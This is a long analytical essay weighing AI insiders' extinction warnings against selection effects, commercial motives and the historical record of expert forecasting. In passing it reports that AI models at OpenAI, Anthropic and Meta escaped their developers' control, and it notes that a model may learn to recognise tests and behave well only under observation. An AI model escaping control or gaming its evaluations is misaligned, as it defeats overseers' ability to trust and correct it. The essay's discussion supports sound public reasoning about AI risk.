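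One of the organisers agreed that the event had selected for certain beliefs, since its subject was existential risk. He also conceded that some talks and popular memos had stressed AI-enabled seizures of power, and that some people had answered the survey after reading them. But he said the organisers had highlighted memos only at the start and then ranked them by attendees' votes, and that some of their own choices had received fewer votes. He thought many attendees had probably answered before reading much, though he did not have the full data. Another commenter thought this missed part of Kulveit's point, because several groups worry about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and some academics. The commenter suggested that a better test of the guest list would be whether it included the fiercest critics of the majority view.

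The organisers could settle the argument about memos by comparing early answers with late ones. That would help with the result about priorities, but it matters much less for the 25% figure, because few people reach such a meeting without having already thought about extinction. The guest list does affect that figure, which the organiser did not dispute. People who devote their careers to existential risk would probably give a high figure even if the true risk were small, so the 25% should barely change an outsider's estimate.

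### Who answered the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts avoided this problem by sending its survey to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues, since publishing there doesn't require an opinion about extinction. But only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted in 2023 took part, and people who consider the risk silly may have ignored the invitation. Critics thought the result was inflated, and Scientific American ran an article titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

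AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that most recipients could not have known what the survey would ask. The invitation said the topic was "the future of AI progress" and offered payment. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so hardly anyone quit over a question about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but human extinction first came up on the third page, and many of them had probably left before reaching it.

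AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part, but it thinks few respondents were safety researchers. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, and nearly every safety researcher would presumably have chosen that answer. Respondents who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. This rules out the simplest version of the selection objection, that enthusiasts produced the 5% median.

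There is weaker evidence about the people who did not take part. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who did so said that one of their reasons was fear that such research would encourage campaigns to slow AI down, or would draw attention away from systemic problems and towards long-term risks. People with these motives are probably less worried about extinction than those who took part, so their absence would inflate the result, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such motives are. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would reduce the result.

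About 1,050 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Even if every researcher who did not respond would have answered 0%, those 1,050 would still make up about 5% of everyone contacted. Non-response could therefore mean that the typical researcher's estimate is below 5%, but it cannot mean that only a tiny group is seriously concerned.

The respondents who had hardly thought about the subject did not join the survey out of concern about AI, but they had not examined the arguments either. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, but, as in Field's survey, it is unclear whether the knowledge or the concern came first. To find out, someone would have to ask randomly chosen researchers to study the arguments on both sides, then compare their estimates before and after.

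### Selection that hides concern or doubt

A researcher who thinks building advanced AI is reckless may refuse a job at Anthropic or OpenAI, and an employee who comes to think so may resign, as Coxon did. *Time is running out for the AI house of cards* (Howell, 2026) mentions another former Anthropic employee, Joe Benton, who called Coxon's description broadly accurate and now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. Each such departure makes the remaining staff a little less worried on average, so a poll of laboratory employees could understate the worry among people with inside knowledge.

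Anthropic also attracts people worried about AI risk. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name such a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

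Together these filters favour people who take the danger seriously and still think it right to build the technology. Amodei, for example, considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. People who consider the danger trivial have less reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals, and people who consider it overwhelming will not work there. Nobody knows which group is missing in larger numbers. A survey that included people who had resigned or turned down offers would help to find out.

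Selection also reduces the number of well-informed sceptics, since people who find the danger absurd have little reason to study it. The AI safety community therefore cannot treat the shortage of such sceptics as evidence for its conclusions, just as astrologers cannot treat astronomers' ignorance of horoscopes as evidence for astrology.

### The claim that warnings sell the product

Many critics think that AI companies, unlike anyone in the examples so far, have a reason to mislead people. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and deserving of enormous investment. He calls this *criti-hype*. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

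This argument predates the current alarm. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring customers off. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, "intentional or not". In his view, the most valuable companies in history need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history.

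Companies rarely advertise in this way. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport means to show how absurd the AI companies' warnings are, but the comparison also shows that the advertising theory requires the danger to come from something customers want. Ford would gain nothing from its report, because a tendency to catch fire doesn't make a truck more useful. An AI model's ability to find flaws in software, however, makes it both dangerous and worth paying for, so a warning about that ability can attract customers.

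Customers want AI that does what they ask, so a warning that a company cannot control its product is much closer to Newport's burning truck. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is such a warning. The advertising theory explains this statement less well than it explains forecasts of astonishing capabilities.

Seymour does not think that people like Coxon and Hubinger are lying. He writes that for the companies "the risk is the justification", on the argument that worse people will build the technology if conscientious people do not. A company benefits when its staff believe this, and it can hire people who already do. Self-interest can therefore work through selection, with money and influence going to people whose sincere beliefs lead them to build AI.

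Profit is a poor explanation of where insiders' beliefs about AI risk came from. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and the main arguments are decades older. The prospect of profit may help explain why some people who hold those beliefs now run very large companies.

Leigh Phillips replied to Seymour a day later in the same magazine, Jacobin, with *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that suspicion is reasonable because Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse and earlier doomsday predictions failed, but points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does come. Past false alarms are a good reason to give the next warning less weight, but they don't make the danger itself less likely.

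### The claim that warnings shut out rivals

Other critics think that the companies want favourable laws more than publicity. This would be *regulatory capture*, in which an industry turns the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out, so such rules would burden its competitors more.

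Howell focuses on Amodei's request for waivers of antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. He interprets the request as a plan for a cartel, in which the leading companies set a common pace and regulation holds back newer rivals. Howell acknowledges that this interpretation is hard to reconcile with the companies' other interests. They have "rubbished their own product" while preparing to list on the stock market at valuations of a trillion dollars or more, and he doubts that anyone will invest in an industry that openly admits to such liabilities.

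A company that sincerely feared an uncontrolled race would need the same waivers. *Pacing the Frontier* explains that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei's first essay says a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Frightened companies and greedy market leaders would both want competitors to slow down with them, so asking for coordination is poor evidence of either motive.

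### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

The accounts differ more in what they predict about behaviour that costs money.

| Account | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Companies dwell on how powerful AI is, say little about their own failures of control, and avoid costly delays |
| Warnings shut out rivals | Companies seek rules that they already meet, and protection from lawsuits and stricter local laws |
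| The speakers believe the warnings | Companies and staff sometimes accept losses that they could have avoided |

Anthropic has accepted at least one delay. In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

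The delay fits sincere fear better than it fits advertising, but it is not strong evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the source for both its length and the reasons for it. Protecting model weights also protects the company's most valuable property, and Amodei himself describes the 14-day wait as a small first step.

The evidence on legislation is mixed. The rules Amodei wants resemble Anthropic's existing practice, as expected under the capture account. But Mowshowitz quotes him saying that US states should stay free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. A company bent on capture should want the opposite on both points. Supporting these positions in an essay is easy, so a better test will come when Congress debates a bill and Anthropic's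 lobbyists have to choose what to fight for.

Altman said in September that it would be an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public, given everything that was happening with safety. If alarm were good advertising, he should have welcomed the moment. Anthropic went ahead and listed on 19 November, in what In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* describes as a record debut. Karpf had already concluded from its preparations that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The listing shows that two months of alarm did not frighten investors away. We can't tell from one sale whether the alarm attracted them, because Anthropic was also growing quickly and had recently become profitable.

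Anthropic has also given up business over a different issue. Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that Amodei resisted letting the Pentagon use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without a human in the loop, and that the Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead. This makes it more believable that Anthropic would sacrifice revenue for a principle. It isn't evidence about extinction risk, because Amodei's objection would make sense even if AI could never escape human control.

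Mowshowitz, who wants much stronger precautions than Amodei does, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. The record is compatible with leaders who believe in the danger and also very much want to win.

### Statements against interest

Warnings from individual employees are easier to judge than warnings from companies, because a company's warning can both help and hurt it. Courts in several countries allow some second-hand testimony if the original speaker's words harmed the speaker's own interests, reasoning that people seldom invent statements that hurt them. Coxon's warning also went against his interests. He gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, as Axios reports, about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. Hinton gave up his job at Google so that he could speak freely.

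A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. People have given up far more than equity for false beliefs. The sacrifice may also bring rewards. Coxon, for example, gained an audience of many millions. Howell sees a conflict of interest even in Benton's case, because he regards METR as a supplier to Anthropic.

Hubinger's statement is harder to classify. He told the public that his employer had not solved its most important problem, which might have damaged the company and his career. But Seymour assumes that Anthropic approved of the statement, and Hubinger kept his job. If Anthropic employees can say such things at little risk to themselves, the statement is weaker evidence that Hubinger believed it.

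Insiders also have an interest in playing down the risks. A company that calls its product safe may sell more of it, attract less regulation, face fewer lawsuits and avoid delays that would put it weeks behind a rival. Staff with valuable shares have a personal reason to believe that the work can continue. Outsiders should not treat a laboratory's reassurances as more objective than its warnings, since both come from people with a great deal of money at stake.

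### Who pays for safety research

Much of the money for AI safety research comes from AI companies and a few donors close to effective altruism. The best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The interests of donors and companies overlap. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and another important donor to safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part.

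Donors who fear AI tend to fund research into its dangers. Researchers who conclude that the danger is negligible weaken their case for another grant, so they have a reason to keep looking for danger, and some may leave the field. Both effects can bias the literature even if no one falsifies a result.

AI Impacts has answered the charge that it biased its survey to please funders. It points out that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little need to please anyone, and that it spent much of the survey's funding on paying respondents, specifically to reduce bias. This is a reasonable defence of one survey, but the wider concern remains. Money for this work may be easy to find only because wealthy people already worry about AI.

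The question of pay is most acute for the independent evaluators Amodei wants inside each company. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that while working beside its employees, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from the same investors who back Anthropic. Karpf points out that the law requires banks to have government supervisors working inside them. He thinks a voluntary scheme would look more like Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's misleading accounts before it collapsed in 2001.

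### What a motive can show

A person's motives affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose, using invented percentages, that an executive with nothing to gain would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If warnings also help to sell the product, the executive might warn 60% of the time when there is no danger, and the ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.3. If the executive would instead lose money by warning, and so would warn 40% of the time when the danger is real and only 5% of the time when it is not, the ratio rises to 8. It therefore matters whether warnings really do bring in money. A sales motive makes a warning less informative without making the danger less likely.

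Motive has no such effect on evidence that outsiders can check. Logs showing whether an AI model broke into another company's systems are the same whoever profits from publishing them. Seymour seems to accept this, because he also argues that language models have no goals of their own, only regularities that researchers describe as goals. If he is right, the case for expecting an AI takeover is much weaker, even if every insider who makes it is selfless. If he is wrong, showing that the warnings work as advertising does not make his argument sound.

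Self-interest can still influence which evidence outsiders see. A company that wants to look powerful may publish its most startling test results, and one that fears regulation may withhold them. Disclosures that embarrass a company are less likely to be attempts to look powerful. After the OpenAI incident, for example, Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar escapes by their own models. Those admissions support the claim that developers do not fully control their current models, even if the same companies' forecasts of superintelligence are pure salesmanship.

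## How well experts forecast: the general record

Premise 4 of the bubble argument is that only insiders' agreement supports their forecast. A good forecasting record would be another kind of support. If people who understand a technology usually foresee where it leads, outsiders have a reason to listen to AI insiders regardless of how many of them agree. Researchers have checked thousands of old forecasts by political experts, engineers and futurists, mostly about subjects other than AI, and the results give a rough base rate for experts in general.

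### Building a technology and forecasting it

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Few people knew more about aircraft than Wilbur, and his knowledge helped him build one, but it didn't help him predict when it would work.

An engineer can test a design and try another if it fails, but a forecaster has to judge the result in advance, along with things that can't be tested in a workshop, such as funding, competition and laws. Forecasting an AI catastrophe means judging how capable the technology will become, what companies will do with it and how governments will respond.

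In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. If AI insiders are similar, Coxon's "end of the decade" deserves more doubt than his belief that the danger is real. However, a forecast without a date is easier to get right than one with a date, so the experts' advantage in predicting whether events would happen may partly reflect the events they chose.

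### When expert intuition is reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out when to trust an expert's intuition. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds, while Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure of his verdicts, but later results showed that they predicted almost nothing.

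Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with rapid, clear feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can spot a dangerous infection before a blood test detects it, because sick babies show early signs and the nurse soon finds out whether the baby was ill. Stock pickers have plenty of practice but no reliable cues, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

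A person's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because people often feel as sure of a bad intuition as of a good one. Kahneman and Klein add that flimsy, redundant evidence tends to make people too confident because it all fits together. Members of a group who rely on the same few sources are especially prone to this overconfidence.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. His review found that astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill within a profession *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal. For example, an auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices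 and much worse at noticing fraud.

AI researchers' expertise is probably fractionated too, meaning that their judgment is more reliable on some questions in their field than on others. Someone who trains models can change one setting, measure the effect within hours or weeks, and repeat this hundreds of times, so their hunches about the next experiment deserve trust. Their forecasts about whether AI will kill everyone don't deserve the same trust, because nobody has seen such an event or received feedback on a prediction of it, and because it depends partly on long-term political developments, which Kahneman and Klein consider close to unpredictable.

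Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. AI safety researchers may face a milder version of this problem, because a model that stops misbehaving in tests after more training may have improved or may have learned to recognise the tests. People who dismiss the danger seem to be proved right by each year without a disaster, but even with a 2% annual risk, about 49 years in 50 would pass without one.

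These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without waiting for feedback, because they can calculate it. If an insider gives an argument for expecting catastrophe, outsiders can examine it step by step. The probability the insider attaches to it is harder to defend, because no known calculation leads from instrumental convergence to 10% rather than 1%. Insiders choose that number largely by intuition, and people in this field have had little chance to develop skilled intuition.

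### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting grew out of a 1984 meeting of a US committee on relations with the Soviet Union. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist on the committee, noticed that eminent colleagues flatly contradicted one another and ignored counter-arguments, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). He then collected predictions from 284 political and economic experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialities. They made about 28,000 predictions, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

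A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. Another example was whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Because the options covered every possibility, Tetlock could compare the experts with a "dart-throwing chimp" that gives each option an equal chance. He could also compare them with simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue.

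The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to the simple rules. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that formal statistical models did better than everyone. Experts also did about as well on countries outside their speciality as within it. Kahneman and Klein write that on long-term political forecasts the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, stresses that other people did worse. Both can be right, because undergraduates who had read only short briefings did worse than the experts. Some knowledge of politics improved the forecasts, but a specialist's extra knowledge added little.

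Experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their profession. Tetlock, borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, called experts who explain most events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions "foxes". Hedgehogs were less accurate than foxes, especially on long-term forecasts about their own subject, where they knew enough to fit almost anything into their theory. Experts who appeared most often in the news also tended to be less accurate than their less famous colleagues.

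Tetlock's finding is a reason to look at how a particular person argues, whichever side that person is on. A critic could call AI safety a community of hedgehogs, because much of its case rests on the idea that very capable systems will seek power. The belief that AI is just a tool, which Field found among the least worried experts, is also one big idea. Some of the safety researchers McLean interviewed thought more like foxes, weighing several kinds of disaster and doubting the standard takeover story.

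The study also leaves out much of what matters for AI. It covered politics and economics, not technology, and the participants worked alone and were not forecasting something they were building themselves. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that the questions looked 1 to 25 years ahead, but Tetlock's 2005 book gave results mostly for forecasts of five years or less. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from popular accounts.

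Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. So specialist knowledge can help with predicting rare, dangerous events decades away, at least when they have some precedent.

### Where superforecasters came from

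Tetlock next looked for people who could forecast better. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group estimated the probability of hundreds of events, such as a fatal violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project.

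The project recruited thousands of volunteers and scored every forecast. After each year it named the most accurate 2% *superforecasters* and put them in teams together. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the following year, so luck cannot explain most of their success. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock said that short training in how to start from comparable past cases also helped, as did algorithms that gave more weight to recent forecasts from people with the best records.

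The scoring method was the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a probability and what happened. In the original version, the scorer adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". A person who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and people get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe.

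According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project's organisers chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%, mostly about events between a month and a year away. Muehlhauser says most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Superforecasters therefore earned their title on short-term, fairly uncertain questions, while most estimates of an AI catastrophe are low probabilities over decades.

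Their scores are of little use for measuring how well they judge such low probabilities. If an event does not happen, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.0002 and someone who gave it 5% scores 0.005. That difference is tiny compared with the gap of 0.8 in the example above, and it would take hundreds of similar questions to show reliably who was right. Even so, superforecasters have shown that they can judge unfamiliar subjects without systematic overconfidence. Most AI insiders have no comparable public record, good or bad.

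### Audits of technology forecasts

Forecasts by technologists are closer to the AI case, and several researchers have checked how they turned out. The most famous set is in *The Year 2000* (1967), where the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and counted it as accurate if the average rating was "Okay" or better.

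About 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts passed. The best included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. He grants that their wording is somewhat ambiguous, and that nobody polled other experts in 1967 to find out how difficult the forecasts were.

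A later series of audits began at the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the largest, which Carie Mullins carried out in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess, and forecasts based on numerical trends did best.

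*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. Forecasts based on quantitative trends were right 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by RAND, an American research organisation, so the low score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

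Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most favourable result, in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, with partial credit for near misses. The average score was 0.76.

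| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45%; computers and communication about 80% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | Event fell within 30% of the forecast's time span | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead; 14% beyond |
| Mullins (2018) | 435 forecasts at least 10 years ahead | Same 30% rule, or the forecaster's own range | 35% |
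| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | Technology tested, on sale or in at least experimental use | 76%; information 87%, physical 65% |

Much of the spread comes from how the predictions were scored. Under the 30% rule, someone who predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010 was right only if it arrived between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti would have counted that prediction as right even if the technology had arrived in 1995. Their approach tests whether forecasters knew what was possible, while the 30% rule also tests whether they knew when it would happen. The pattern resembles what Fye and colleagues found about experts, although the two audits also used different sources.

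Two studies, one by Albright and one by Kott and Perconti, found that forecasts about information technology did much better than those about physical technology. Albright suggested that information technology was easier to predict because the power and cost of computers improved steadily. AI is an information technology whose recent progress has also followed measurable trends, so these findings are a modest reason to take insiders seriously about what AI will be able to do.

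This evidence supports the catastrophe claim much less. The audits mostly asked whether a technology would exist or a quantity would reach a certain level, and rarely whether a technology would cause a disaster. Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that arrived when nobody had predicted them, which they call perhaps the more profound limitation of their study. Failing to foresee a dangerous development can matter more than predicting a technology that never appears.

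### Why long-range records are hard to score

Muehlhauser reviewed these audits in 2019 for the donor Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge, such as the 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By contrast, anyone can check the 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). Some precise forecasts can't be checked either, because the relevant statistics have disappeared or conflict with one another.

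Most long-range forecasters also gave no number for their confidence, so nobody can measure their calibration. Researchers often lack a baseline too, so they cannot tell a good forecaster from someone who made easy predictions, such as that the world's population would exceed five billion. The Mullins audits used random guesses as a baseline, but Muehlhauser did not find it convincing.

He adds that forecasters who never expected anyone to check their work had little reason to be careful, that the studies were not designed to show why some forecasts succeeded, and that forecasters in other settings may not resemble the people whose forecasts matter now. Hubinger's estimate avoids some of these faults because it gives a number, a deadline and a clear outcome, although nobody will be left to score it if that outcome occurs.

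### Three warnings from inside technical fields

Percentages from audits are a poor guide to warnings, which differ from ordinary forecasts because people may act on them. Three well-known cases show how differently warnings can turn out.

**The nuclear chain reaction.** In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could sustain itself and perhaps produce a bomb. He patented the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but few colleagues took him seriously. He did not know which element would work, and in December 1938, having nearly given up, he told the Admiralty it could drop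 the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin obtained the evidence that uranium atoms can split.

Experts still disagreed about whether a chain reaction in uranium was likely. Szilard later recalled that Enrico Fermi called one a remote possibility and, when asked what that meant, said 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Fermi led the team that produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in 1942. In 1945, two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Japan.

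Szilard urged physicists to keep their results secret. A French team published anyway in 1939, but American physicists began to withhold results the next year, which may have hindered German research. Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb, and the warning helped to start the project that produced the American bomb. He was right about the physics, but Germany never built the bomb he feared.

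**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg, who had planned such an experiment himself, asked scientists worldwide to suspend the riskiest work. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of it, with stricter safety rules for experiments that might be more dangerous.

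James Watson, who had signed Berg's request, now opposed restrictions, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate. Other critics thought the rules too weak and objected that scientists were regulating themselves. No known epidemic has resulted from the research. Later experiments suggested that most of it was far less dangerous than people had feared, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. The precautions probably prevented little harm in ordinary experiments, though nobody can be sure about the most dangerous ones, which the rules prohibited. The Asilomar scientists had warned of a danger they could not yet measure but had not predicted an epidemic, so they were not exactly wrong.

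**Nanotechnology.** In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. He warned that if such machines could copy themselves, they might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Drexler and a few supporters founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the warning to a much wider audience.

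Many chemists thought Drexler's molecular machines were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that no mechanical fingers could be small and precise enough to place individual atoms. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need self-copying machines, so builders could avoid the danger they posed. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built the general-purpose machines it described, so the Foresight Institute's safety guidelines have not been tested.

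Critics of AI safety may see a parallel in Drexler's case, where a small community with its own institute worried about a technology that the relevant experts rejected. Szilard was in a similar position in 1933, with even fewer supporters. Each man faced opposition from a Nobel laureate in a closely related field, which proved wrong in Szilard's case and has so far held up in Drexler's. The discovery of fission and the measurement of the neutrons it released changed minds about Szilard's idea, and other laboratories could repeat those results within weeks.

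### How the reference class changes the answer

To turn these records into a base rate for AI, an outsider has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases they treat as comparable. This choice can affect the estimate more than any later step.

The track record for a forecast that AI will be able to do most professional work within 25 years depends on which past forecasts are considered comparable. About 87% were right among the information technology forecasts that Kott and Perconti examined, compared with 45% for all of Kahn and Wiener's innovations and 14% for the long-range technology forecasts that Fye and colleagues checked. The audits don't show which figure to use, but an outsider can narrow the range by deciding what the forecast has to get right. The 14% suits a forecast that AI will reach this level in a particular year, while the higher figures are a closer fit for a forecast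 that it will do so by that year.

Human extinction is harder to forecast, because no technology has ever caused it. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n cases without the event, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next case. An outsider who counts 20 world-changing technologies, such as agriculture, gunpowder and electricity, gets 1/22, or about 4.5%. Counting 1,000 inventions gives about 0.1%. The two estimates use the same historical record and differ only in what they count as a comparable case.

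Some people worried about AI prefer a different reference class, encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans reached Europe, and so did many large animals in Australia and the Americas after people arrived there. Climate may have contributed to some of these losses, but the base rate still looks far higher than 4.5%. A sceptic can answer that AI is a product people design, test and sell, not a rival species. The two sides disagree about whether AI will stay under control as other products do, so choosing either class assumes much of the answer.

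Using several classes exposes the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose an outsider gives 90% weight to a class that implies a 0.1% risk and 10% weight to one that implies a 50% risk. The combined estimate is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the class they consider less suitable. If they cut that class's weight to 1%, the estimate falls to 0.6%. Two reasonable people could therefore agree about every historical case and still differ by a factor of about eight, because they disagree about how closely advanced AI resembles a rival species.

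The three warnings are also a poor reference class because people remember them for being dramatic or instructive, and have forgotten many others that nobody acted on and nothing confirmed. To find out how often such warnings come true, a researcher would need a list compiled before anyone knew the outcomes.

### Why extinction cannot appear in the record

Even a complete list could not include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be alive to add it. Because of this selection effect, every history anyone can write will contain no human extinctions, whether the risks people faced were tiny or large.

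Philosophers disagree about how much evidence this removes. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that past dangers were small. Others reply that survival is weak evidence if observers could only find themselves among the survivors. Any evidence it does provide concerns nuclear weapons and earlier technologies, which could not make plans or improve themselves.

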